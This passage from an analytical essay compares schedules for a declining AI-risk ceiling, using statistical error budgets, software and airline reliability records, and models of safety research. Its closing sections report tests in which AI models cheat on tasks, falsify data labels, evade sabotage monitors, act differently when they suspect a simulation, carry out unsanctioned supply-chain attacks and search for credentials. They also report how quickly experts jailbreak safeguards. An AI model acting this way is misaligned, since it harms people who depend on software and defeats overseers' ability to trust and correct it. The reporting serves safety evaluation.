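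Alpha-spending detected less than 20 percent of real effects in every setting. LORD++ did much better unless real effects were very rare. SAFFRON detected more than LORD++ once more than 5 percent of the tested effects were real, and above 70 percent it detected more than running every test at the 5 percent level. A different sequence could not have helped alpha-spending much, since even dividing the total equally among exactly 1,000 tests would, by the same arithmetic, detect only about 26 percent of real effects.

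The gap is just as wide in the mouse data, which contain 172,328 tests. Here are the numbers of genetic effects that each method finds, according to Robertson and colleagues:

| Method | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | 795 |
| Fixed level of 0.0001 | 4,158 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 |

Of these methods, only alpha-spending keeps to the kind of fixed total a risk ceiling needs. The fixed level, which is equivalent to a flat cap, could produce up to 17 false positives on average over this many tests, and more if testing continued. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, a list of 8,517 discoveries may contain about 430 false ones. That is acceptable for a map of the mouse genome, but no number of successes could make up for one extinction. The advantage of the newer rules therefore doesn't carry over to AI risk, and neither do exponents chosen to suit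 them.

Even under these rules, a researcher can lose nearly all the allowance during a long stretch without real effects, because they make almost no discoveries. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Only an exceptionally strong effect can end it, unless the rule lets the researcher stop testing for a while to recover. A risk ceiling has no such recovery, because a safe year uses less of the total but never adds to it.

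*e-GAI* (2025) develops versions of LORD and SAFFRON for e-values, an alternative to p-values, with a new way of allocating the allowance. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) considers medical trials that, like STAMPEDE, keep adding treatments. It finds the overall power of alpha-spending unconvincing because later treatments get such low significance levels, and describes equal shares as an option only if the maximum number of treatments is known. Small later shares are therefore still a practical problem, but neither paper adds evidence on whether a geometric or power-law decline handles it better.

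### Privacy budgets for endless data

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they repeatedly publish statistics about people. Under differential privacy, a publisher adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. A privacy budget, ε, limits how much the results may reveal in total, and each publication uses some of it. A smaller share of the budget means more noise, so a publisher who uses too much of it early can release only very inaccurate figures later.

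Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2014) tested two ways of dividing such a budget in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*. Both rules save budget by publishing nothing new when the figures have hardly changed. The first, Budget Distribution, uses half of what remains for each new publication, so the shares fall geometrically. The second, Budget Absorption, gives every time step an equal share and lets a publication absorb the shares of skipped steps. The publisher must then publish nothing new for the same number of steps.

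The simulations tested both rules on traffic counts for 25,936 roads in Rome and on visits to 89,997 pages of the 1998 football World Cup website. Budget Absorption was more accurate overall, with an average error up to 46 percent smaller on the traffic data and 51 percent smaller on the website data. The two rules were about equally accurate when the figures changed slowly. On the roads where traffic varied most, the relative error was 24 percent under the geometric rule and 13 percent under Budget Absorption.

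The geometric rule becomes less accurate when many publications share the same budget. Kellaris and colleagues derive an error bound for it whose main term is 4(2^m − 1)/(mε), where m is the number of publications. With ε = 1, this term is 4 for one publication, 9.3 for three and 409 for ten.

But Budget Absorption is not a power law, so its better performance is not direct evidence about how the two schedules compare. The geometric rule in this experiment is also extreme. It halves the available budget with every use, whereas the running example reduces the ceiling by 9.5 percent a year. The result is better evidence for keeping some allowance in reserve and for letting people save what they don't use. The enforced silence afterwards might also interest a regulator who worried that developers would save up risk for a single dangerous year.

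Kellaris and colleagues apply the budget to a moving window of time, and the publisher can reuse budget once it falls outside the window, so neither rule has to make a finite total last forever. They chose a window because protecting everything a person ever does in an endless stream would eventually require unlimited noise. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) keeps the window but lets its length differ between people. In its example with equal shares, shortening the window from eight steps to four reduces the average squared error from 128 to 32.

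A risk regulator could adopt a moving window too, but like a flat cap, it would let the cumulative hazard grow without limit.

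## Accident and failure records: which curve real risks follow

Engineers have to measure how quickly a danger declines, rather than choosing the rate as a statistician can for an allowance. They have decades of records for software, machinery and airlines. The usual explanation for the curves in these records is that a system starts with many faults, some of which cause failures far more often than others, and that engineers remove each fault after it causes a failure.

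### Why a mixture of faults produces a power law

Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and engineers fix it permanently after the first failure. The chance that the fault remains at time t is e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the system's expected failure rate. The total expected rate is the sum of these terms over all faults.

Take a program with two faults, one of which causes a failure about once a year and the other about once in ten years.

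| Years of use | Expected failures per year | Share from the slow fault | Fall over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 9% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 20% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 90% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.037 | 99.9% | 9.6% |

Each fault's contribution to the failure rate falls exponentially, but the total does not, because the contributions fall at different speeds. With two faults, once engineers have probably found the one whose contribution falls faster, the failure rate falls only as quickly as the slower contribution. The slowdown lasts longer when there are more faults and a wider range of rates.

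Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, work out the result for N faults whose rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The expected failure rate after time t is

Nαβ/(1 + βt)^(α+1),

where α and β set the shape and scale of the distribution. This is a power law with exponent α + 1 and time scale 1/β. A large α means that the faults have nearly equal rates, and the curve is then almost exponential.

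Both schedules in the running example fit this description. If the expected number of fatal faults is 0.01 and each has a rate of exactly 0.1 a year, the hazard is 0.001·e^(−t/10), which is the geometric schedule. If the rates instead follow a gamma distribution with α = 1 and the same average of 0.1, the hazard is 0.001/(1 + t/10)², which is the power-law schedule. Each fault can strike only once, so the total in both cases equals the expected number of faults, 0.01.

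The percentage rate at which failures are declining at any moment equals the average rate at which the remaining faults cause failures, weighted by each fault's contribution to the total. Faults that cause failures more often tend to be removed first, so this average can stay constant or fall, but it can't rise. With steady use and reliable repairs, the failure rate therefore can't fall faster than a geometric decline that starts at the same percentage.

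### Four models of reliability

Engineers have used these ideas to build models that predict failures. Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model assumes that all faults are equally likely to be found, which gives an exponential decline in the failure rate. Littlewood's 1981 model lets the rates at which faults cause failures follow a gamma distribution. In *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, Musa and Okumoto (1984) proposed a hyperbolic curve, in which each repair tends to improve the program less than the one before.

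The oldest of the four describes hardware. In 1964 J. T. Duane studied hydro-mechanical devices, generators and a jet engine. He divided total failures to date by total operating time and found that this average fell along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. The slope measures how fast reliability improves, according to SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that many other engineers found similar lines over the next three decades.

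| Model | Failure rate over time | Total number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | exponential | finite |
| Littlewood | power law, exponent above 1 | finite |
| Musa–Okumoto | power law, exponent 1 | unlimited |
| Duane | power law, exponent below 1 | unlimited |

Duane's exponent α has to be below 1. If the average number of failures per hour over the first T hours falls as T^(−α), the total number of failures grows as T^(1−α). If α were above 1, that total would shrink over time, which is impossible. For any α below 1, the total grows without limit.

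The choice of model matters most in predictions beyond the data. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) fit an exponential model to 98 failures of a program under test and estimate that the failure rate fell from 12.97 to 0.85 per hour of processor time. Reaching 0.05 an hour would take about six more failures and repairs on an exponential curve with those values, but about 100 more on a hyperbolic curve that made the same drop over the same 98 failures. The second figure is an illustrative calculation, since Musa and Ackerman report only the exponential fit.

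Duane's cumulative averages can also fall without any progress. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes a simple case in which a brief cluster of early failures is followed by a constant failure rate. Suppose a machine fails ten times almost immediately and then once a year. Its cumulative average is 11 failures a year after one year, 2 after ten years and 1.1 after a hundred, although the actual rate has not changed since the early failures. A regulator who judged AI hazard by its average since the rule began could mistake a similar decline for progress.

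### What software failures look like

The best-known evidence for a power law in software comes from Edward Adams, who studied the defects in IBM's mainframe operating systems in 1984. He found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from early removal of a fairly small number of defects that caused frequent failures. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, cites his data as the first measurement of a failure rate that falls in proportion to 1/t.

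They show that such a curve arises if each tenfold range of failure rates contains about the same number of faults. In Adams's tables, this pattern holds for the faults with lower failure rates. Those with higher rates follow a different pattern, which by calculation would make the program's overall failure rate fall only in proportion to 1/√t at first. Neither decline can continue forever in a program with a finite number of faults, but 1/t can describe the failure rate well for as long as anyone uses the program.

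*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that Mullen later fitted the same data better by replacing Adams's power law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the fault rates form a bell curve. The log-normal also fitted the failures of the Stratus operating system well.

A plausible reason is that a program reaches a particular line of code only after a series of branches. The chance of executing that line is therefore a product of many probabilities, and such products tend towards a log-normal distribution. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. They found that the execution rates of its blocks of code were close to log-normal, as were the failure rates of its known faults.

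A log-normal mixture has a finite total, but its failure rate falls slowly. The IBM and Stratus products have spreads between 2.6 and 3.5 on a natural logarithmic scale. With a spread of 3, the failure rate falls about 15-fold between the typical fault's expected time to failure and ten times that time. The running example's power-law schedule falls 30-fold between year 10 and year 100. By this comparison, large operating systems improve more slowly than even the power-law schedule.

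However, a good fit is weak evidence about the distant future. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes a paper by Miller and Ariela Sofer on what the competing models have in common. If use is steady and repairs are perfect, the failure rate falls, the fall slows, the slowing slows, and so on. Almost any curve with these properties is possible, including both of our schedules. Sofer and Miller conclude that no single family of curves is correct in general, and that a model may fit past failures well and still predict badly.

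### A limit that doesn't depend on the fault rates

Bishop and Bloomfield's 1996 paper avoids the choice of curve. By time t, engineers have almost certainly found any fault with a very high rate, while a fault with a very low rate contributes little. The largest contribution comes from somewhere in between. The derivative of λe^(−λt) with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate, the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. So N faults can't leave an expected failure rate above

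N/(et).

After ten years of use, a program that started with 100 faults would have at most 3.7 expected failures a year, whatever the rates of its faults. This bound falls only as 1/t, so its total over time grows without limit, even though the program can fail at most 100 times. The totals differ because the bound assumes the worst possible rates at each date, and no single set of faults can be the worst at every date.

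In the running example, with an expected 0.01 fatal faults, the bound after 100 years is 0.000037 a year. This is 4.5 times the power-law rate at that date and about 810 times the geometric rate. Assessors relying on the bound alone would need 445 years of use to show that the hazard was as low as the power-law schedule requires in year 100, and about 81,000 years for the geometric schedule.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure data. In an experiment with three versions of a program and 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the bound required. The clearest exception was a fault the programmers had introduced while fixing another. In two commercial data sets, reliability sometimes dropped below the bound, possibly because people had started using the software differently.

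The same happened with a Brazilian telephone switch after many years of accumulated use, apparently because new installations exposed faults that earlier ones hadn't. Over the whole period its failure rate fell from about one a day to one a year, and a refined version of the bound predicted this within a factor of three. Reductions of several hundredfold are therefore possible, at least for a mass-produced product whose makers can observe many failures. (They assumed 175 faults, half as many again as were known, so the agreement depends partly on that guess.)

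Changes in use are a more serious problem for AI. Brady and colleagues note that when a new tester takes over a tested program, important bugs often appear quickly. Testing removes only the faults that the tests can trigger. An AI system that people keep using in new ways, or that its developers replace every few months, would not get the long period of steady use that the bound assumes.

### Fifty years of airline safety

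Airlines have a longer record of falling risk, and it counts deaths instead of software failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a scheduled flight will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives their figures, which end in 2022. The yearly reductions in the table are calculated between the midpoints of successive periods.

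| Period | Boardings per death | Yearly reduction since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.0% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7.1% |

A constant percentage decline fits this record well. The best-fitting rate is 7.4 percent a year, and no period differs from the fitted curve by more than about 20 percent. The percentage reductions do not shrink over time, and the largest came in the fourth of the five intervals.

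A power law with an exponent of 2 does much worse than an exponential curve. When both are fitted to the first two periods, the power law predicts that flying would become 10 times safer between the first period and the last, and the exponential curve predicts 37 times safer. Flying actually became 39 times safer. A power law with a much higher exponent could match the data, but it would be almost geometric over this time span.

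These averages combine countries with very different risks. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups, and the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safer groups. In the third it was 36.5 times as high as in the first, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million, a level the world as a whole had reached about two decades earlier. Much of the remaining risk is therefore in countries where improvement started from a worse position, as with the slow faults in a program.

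Even a record this long can't show whether the risk fell in a particular year. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, points out that only seven of the four billion passengers who flew in 2017 died in accidents, or about 1 in 570 million. That is far below the average of the years before or after. In the two safer groups of countries, one crash in 2022 accounted for 123 of the 153 deaths over five years. Regulators who used deaths to judge a yearly ceiling would therefore mostly be measuring chance.

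A steadily falling curve for known dangers can also leave out a much larger new one. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that infections on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths from Covid-19 between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people who caught it from passengers. They report these deaths separately because the main series covers accidents and attacks. At 2017's four billion passengers a year, that series implies about 1,500 deaths in five years, less than a third as many.

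### Risk per flight and risk per year

The airline figures measure risk per boarding, whereas a ceiling limits risk per year. If the risk per flight falls by 7 percent a year and the number of flights grows by 5 percent, the yearly risk falls by only about 2 percent (0.93 × 1.05 ≈ 0.977). If the number of flights grew by more than 7.5 percent a year, the yearly risk would rise.

The next table compares the airline record with the two schedules over 47.5 years, from the midpoint of the record's first period to the midpoint of its last. The growth rate of 5 percent is an assumption.

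| Measure | Reduction over 47.5 years |
|---|---|
| Airline risk per boarding | 39-fold |
| Airline risk per year, with 5% growth | 3.9-fold |
| Power-law rate | 33-fold |
| Geometric rate | 116-fold |

Airlines' risk per boarding has fallen slightly more than the power-law schedule requires, and about a third as much as the geometric schedule requires. Their total yearly risk has fallen far less than either schedule requires. Risk per boarding has fallen 7.4 percent a year, which with 5 percent annual growth in boardings is a 2.8 percent fall in yearly risk. The power-law schedule's yearly reduction drops to 7.4 percent after about 16 years and to 2.8 percent around year 60.

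The same distinction affects the shape of the curve. The mixture-of-faults model describes how risk falls with accumulated use. If use grows by a constant percentage each year, a power law in accumulated use becomes an exponential in calendar time. With 5 percent growth, a 7 percent yearly fall in risk per flight corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5 in accumulated flights. The airline record may therefore be a power law that looks geometric because flying has grown. In that case, we would expect the yearly percentage improvement to start shrinking if the number of flights stopped growing.

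Growth can speed up learning about AI in the same way, but it also increases exposure. If the danger is proportional to use and use doubles every year, developers would have to cut the risk per use by 55 percent a year to meet the geometric ceiling. Some dangers, such as those that arise while a company is training a new model, may depend little on use. In that case, a low risk per use would not show that the yearly hazard was low.

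### When nobody can learn from the failure

Airlines have improved partly because investigators could study crashes and prevent similar ones. In the fault model, too, each repair follows a failure. But after an irreversible catastrophe, either nobody is left to make the repair or the survivors lack the power to. With the running example's total, there is a 99 percent chance that no such failure ever occurs, so developers would have to learn almost everything from tests, research and lesser incidents.

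An estimated hazard can also fall without any repair. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) consider a constant but unknown hazard. If our initial beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, its expected value after t years of survival is α/(β + t). This expected value declines hyperbolically because surviving is evidence that the true hazard is low.

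The same reasoning can produce the whole power-law schedule. Suppose there is just under a 1 percent chance that AI has any fatal fault, and that the rate of such a fault is unknown but averages 0.1 a year. If people survive for ten years, they should expect a quarter of the initial hazard, even if developers have done no safety work. Assessors could therefore report that a company had met its falling ceiling when nothing had changed except how long people had survived.

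That conclusion would be correct if the initial 1 percent were correct, but surviving the first decade would give us little evidence about that figure. If there were ten times as many expected faults, every hazard would be ten times as high, and people would still have a 95 percent chance of surviving the decade, compared with 99.5 percent in the running example.

Long safety records have a related bias because they exist mainly for technologies that people kept using. Commercial jets became safe enough to justify fifty years of expansion, whereas people abandoned passenger airships too early to leave a comparable record. Anyone who uses aviation as a model for AI therefore assumes that AI will also become safe enough to keep using. People could also meet a risk ceiling by abandoning a dangerous technology, but only if they could do so before a catastrophe.

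The risk from an industry can also rise while the risk from each of its systems declines. Suppose developers release a new AI system every year, keep the old ones in use, and introduce an expected 0.01 fatal faults with each. Even if the hazard from each system followed the geometric or power-law schedule exactly, the combined hazard would rise towards 0.01 a year, ten times the starting rate of the running example, and its cumulative total would grow without limit. To keep that total finite, developers would have to make each new system safer than the last, quickly enough that the expected numbers of fatal faults across all systems add up to a finite sum.

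## Modelled and measured rates of AI risk reduction

### How safety knowledge lowers the hazard

Developers can make each new AI system safer than the last if what they have learned about safety carries over to it. Some recent economic models represent this knowledge as a stock, S, and multiply the hazard by e^(−S). Adding the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) to S halves the hazard, whatever the value of S.

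The path of the hazard then depends on how S grows. If S grows by the same amount every year, the hazard at a fixed level of capability falls by the same percentage every year, which is a geometric decline. If S grows with the logarithm of time, as S = p·ln(1 + t/τ), the multiplier becomes

e^(−S) = (1 + t/τ)^(−p),

which is a power law.

If developers start exactly at the ceiling of the running example, S has to grow by 0.1 a year forever under the geometric schedule. Under the power-law schedule, it has to grow at a rate of 0.2 a year at first, 0.1 by year 10 and 0.018 by year 100. Choosing a schedule therefore means predicting the returns to safety research. A regulator who picks the geometric schedule assumes that a year of research will cut the hazard by as large a percentage in the next century as it does now.

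### What one calibration implies

Gan's model of an AI takeoff uses this multiplier. A lab that puts the usual 5 percent of its computing power into safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard every month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the same rate per year, with twelve months of research multiplying the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. That is a yearly reduction of 64 percent, compared with 9.5 percent in the geometric schedule, and S grows about ten times as fast as that schedule requires.

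The rate comes from a judgment, in the worked example behind the AI Futures Project's monthly cap, that regulation reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This is a fall in cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues. Waiting for a year adds 0.018 to the hazard, so the knowledge gained in that year has to reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493, or by a factor of 0.36.

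Gan acknowledges that treating the regulation as a pause is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the pause reduced the probability only to 60 percent, the same equation would give a yearly reduction of 36 percent. A fall from 75 to 72 percent would be enough to match the geometric schedule.

Four preprints by Gan, all dated November 2026, share this calibration, so their agreement on the rate doesn't confirm it. Gan also writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

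The same model shows how productive the research must be to meet a ceiling before a rival catches up. To meet Gan's ceiling of about 5 percent a month, the lab must cut the final model's unprotected hazard 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings. If the lab moves all its computing power into safety, it uses 20 times as much for safety as before, but because of diminishing returns it learns only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 take 17.2 months.

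The lab has 30 months, so safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as the calibration implies (17.2/30). If a regulator can't rule out a lower figure, no policy can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline. If the figure is at least 69 percent, the lab can meet both by doing only safety research for a year, then developing at the original pace while keeping all its spare computing power in safety research. Gan leaves open whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent. Even at 57 percent, a lab with the usual safety share would cut the hazard at fixed capability by 45 percent a year.

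If research is weaker still, a flat ceiling can increase the total risk. At half the fitted productivity, Gan's simulated lab finishes 25 months late, and at a quarter it finishes 52 months late. Spending so long near the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 82 and 95 percent respectively. Those figures assume that full speed carries a 75 percent risk regardless of research productivity. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling still helps at half productivity, lowering the chance from 94 to 88 percent. A declining ceiling would limit the total risk, but the lab would take even longer to comply.

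### When capability keeps rising

All these rates apply at a fixed level of capability. Over the 18 months of Gan's takeoff, growth in capability and development speed would multiply the hazard by about 1,200 if nobody learned anything about safety. Research at the usual share divides it by 4.7, so the hazard still rises about 250-fold, even though safety knowledge grows at ten times the rate the geometric schedule requires.

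A lab could permanently stop developing stronger models at the start of the takeoff. Its existing model's hazard would start at 0.00235 a month, and with the usual safety share the total over all time would be 0.027. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, the total would be just under 0.01, the same as in the running example. The lab would exceed the geometric ceiling for about the first 15 months, because its hazard would start at 28 times the running example's rate. Both totals assume that research stays equally productive forever.

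Slowing down, like stopping, helps by giving researchers more time to learn before stronger models arrive. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce that chance to about 4 percent. By the end of the slower takeoff, knowledge would have cut the hazard at any given capability about 380-fold. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose people to each model for longer, and the limits on research that Gan simulates would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

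*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that a lab should do more of its safety research early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining hazard. Shifting computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if full speed is less dangerous. This is another reason for large early reductions in risk, provided that later models still benefit from what researchers learn early.

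A pause in AI development may not last long. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two rival countries can sustain one for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both commit to verified safety research. The pause becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows, because a country that secretly resumed development would catch up sooner. At the calibrated rate, 18.9 months of research would achieve the risk reduction that the geometric schedule spreads over 16 years and the power-law schedule over 13. If research reduced the hazard by only 9.5 percent a year, an 18.9-month pause would lower it by 15 percent.

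### When research gets harder or knowledge goes out of date

Gan varies the productivity of safety research from 0.25 to 1.5 times the fitted value, and also lets it triple as models improve. Productivity does not fall over time in any of these versions, although falling productivity would turn a geometric decline into a power law.

The next table adds calculated values for that case. Research starts at the calibrated rate under both assumptions, and the logarithmic version has an exponent of 2 and a time scale of 1.9 years. The figures are the share of the initial hazard that remains if capability stays fixed.

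| Time | Constant returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% | 43% |
| 18 months | 21% | 32% |
| 5 years | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 years | 0.003% | 2.6% |

The two versions are still fairly similar at the end of an 18-month takeoff, but after ten years the hazard is about 800 times as high with logarithmic returns as in the other version. A calibration based on one year's pause is therefore little help in judging which schedule developers could follow for decades.

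Constant returns may also depend on growth in computing power. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and learning depends on the share of it devoted to safety. A lab that keeps its share constant therefore uses twice as much computing power for each unit of knowledge as it did six months earlier. The same figures would fit a lab whose knowledge grows with the logarithm of all the computing power it has used for safety, and whose hazard falls by 40 percent each time that total doubles.

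That interpretation isn't Gan's. Under it, if the lab's computing power stopped growing, its hazard would fall as a power law with an exponent of about 0.75, and its cumulative hazard would grow without limit. Starting from the running example's initial rate, the lab would exceed the geometric ceiling after about 27 years and the power-law ceiling after about 31.

Knowledge can also lose its value when models change. If half of it is lost over the takeoff, the policy that otherwise works with research at 69 percent of its calibrated productivity needs 107 percent.

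This kind of loss could stop the decline. If capability kept rising at the takeoff's average pace, the lab would lose 37 percent of its existing knowledge every year, and S would level off at 2.2, where new learning only replaces what is lost. Safety knowledge would then cut the hazard of each new model to about a ninth of its unprotected level at most. Developers could not follow either schedule for long, because both ceilings approach zero. If capability rose a tenth as fast, S could reach 22.

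### What testers have measured

Nobody can observe catastrophic hazard directly, but testers measure how often AI models misbehave and how hard their safeguards are to defeat. One such measure is how often a model cheats while operating a computer through its graphical interface, with prompts that discourage cheating. This rate fell across three successive Anthropic models, from 31.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes on Anthropic's results in *Section 4a*.

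The first step is a reduction of 35 percent and the second is one of 82 percent, for a combined reduction of 88 percent. The first and last models appeared within a few months of each other, so the annualised reduction would be even higher. But the three models belong to different product lines, and three points are too few to choose a curve.

Safeguards against misuse have improved faster still. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

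At that pace, the time needed would rise about 1,800-fold in a year, but it is absurd to extrapolate that far from a single comparison. The experts still broke every system they tested. Protection was also uneven, since finding a way to misuse a model for biology took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering, which suggests they won't continue automatically as models become more intelligent.

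OpenAI's models show a smaller improvement. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 69 percent.

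*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites an outside test by Apollo Research that gave a similar result. Sol falsified data labels in 0.36 percent of cases and Astra in 0.17 percent, a reduction of 53 percent. If every generation brought the same reduction, the yearly reduction would be 53 percent with one generation a year and 78 percent with two.

But some measures got worse. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, according to Socket. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on. Transformer notes the institute's caveat that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently in the real world. However, models from other companies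 had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before causing real security incidents.

Anthropic's results are mixed too. Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5, with some increases. The later Claude Opus 5 did better than its predecessors in an automated audit of behaviour. In internal use, however, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions about as often as Claude Mythos 5, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

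It can even be unclear what percentage a score has fallen by. The notes in *Automated Behavioral Audit* give Mythos Preview a score of about 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 10 for misalignment in test environments, compared with 1.84 to 2.0 for earlier models. The score is 25 to 31 percent lower, while its excess above the minimum of 1 is 55 to 62 percent lower, and neither figure is a change in probability.

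### From misbehaviour to catastrophic hazard

The companies' own risk assessments have moved in the opposite direction from many of these measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The card for Opus 4.8, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, rates the risk as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The blogger's explanation is that alignment techniques are improving, but capabilities are improving faster.

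The hazard from a model can rise even as its rate of misbehaviour falls. The hazard is the product of how many opportunities the model has to misbehave, how often it does so, and how likely each act is to end in catastrophe. If the rate of misbehaviour fell by 53 percent and use doubled, the number of incidents would fall by only 6 percent. If greater capability also made each incident modestly more likely to end in catastrophe, the hazard would rise.

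Testers may also be missing more of the misbehaviour. The post *GPT-6 Astra* argues that misbehaving less often but hiding it better is a dangerous combination, and says that Astra can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* accepts that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's written reasoning. If monitors caught Astra's misbehaviour only 47 percent as often as Sol's, that alone would explain the entire fall in flags. Models' awareness of being tested adds to the uncertainty. By one measure, it was about 30 percent higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6.

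Even an accurate measure covers only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Suppose half the hazard fell by 88 percent a year, like the cheating rate, and the other half stayed constant. The total would fall by 44 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. The hazard that nobody is reducing soon determines how fast the total falls, as the slow faults do in a program.

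Even with better measurements, assessors would need a long time to tell which curve the hazard was following. In the running example, the power-law rate stays between 0.68 and 2 times the geometric rate for the first 38 years, so assessors whose estimates could be wrong by a factor of two would have trouble telling the curves apart before then.

Capability growth may matter more than the choice of curve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. If the hazard grew in proportion, it would rise 2.8-fold a year, and Gan's calibrated rate of safety research would barely hold it constant. To stay within the geometric ceiling, developers would have to cut the hazard at fixed capability by 68 percent a year. The power-law schedule would require annual cuts of 71 percent at first and still 65 percent after a century.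 With logarithmic returns to safety research, developers would eventually exceed both ceilings. The power law's smaller late reductions would make compliance much easier only after capability growth slowed.
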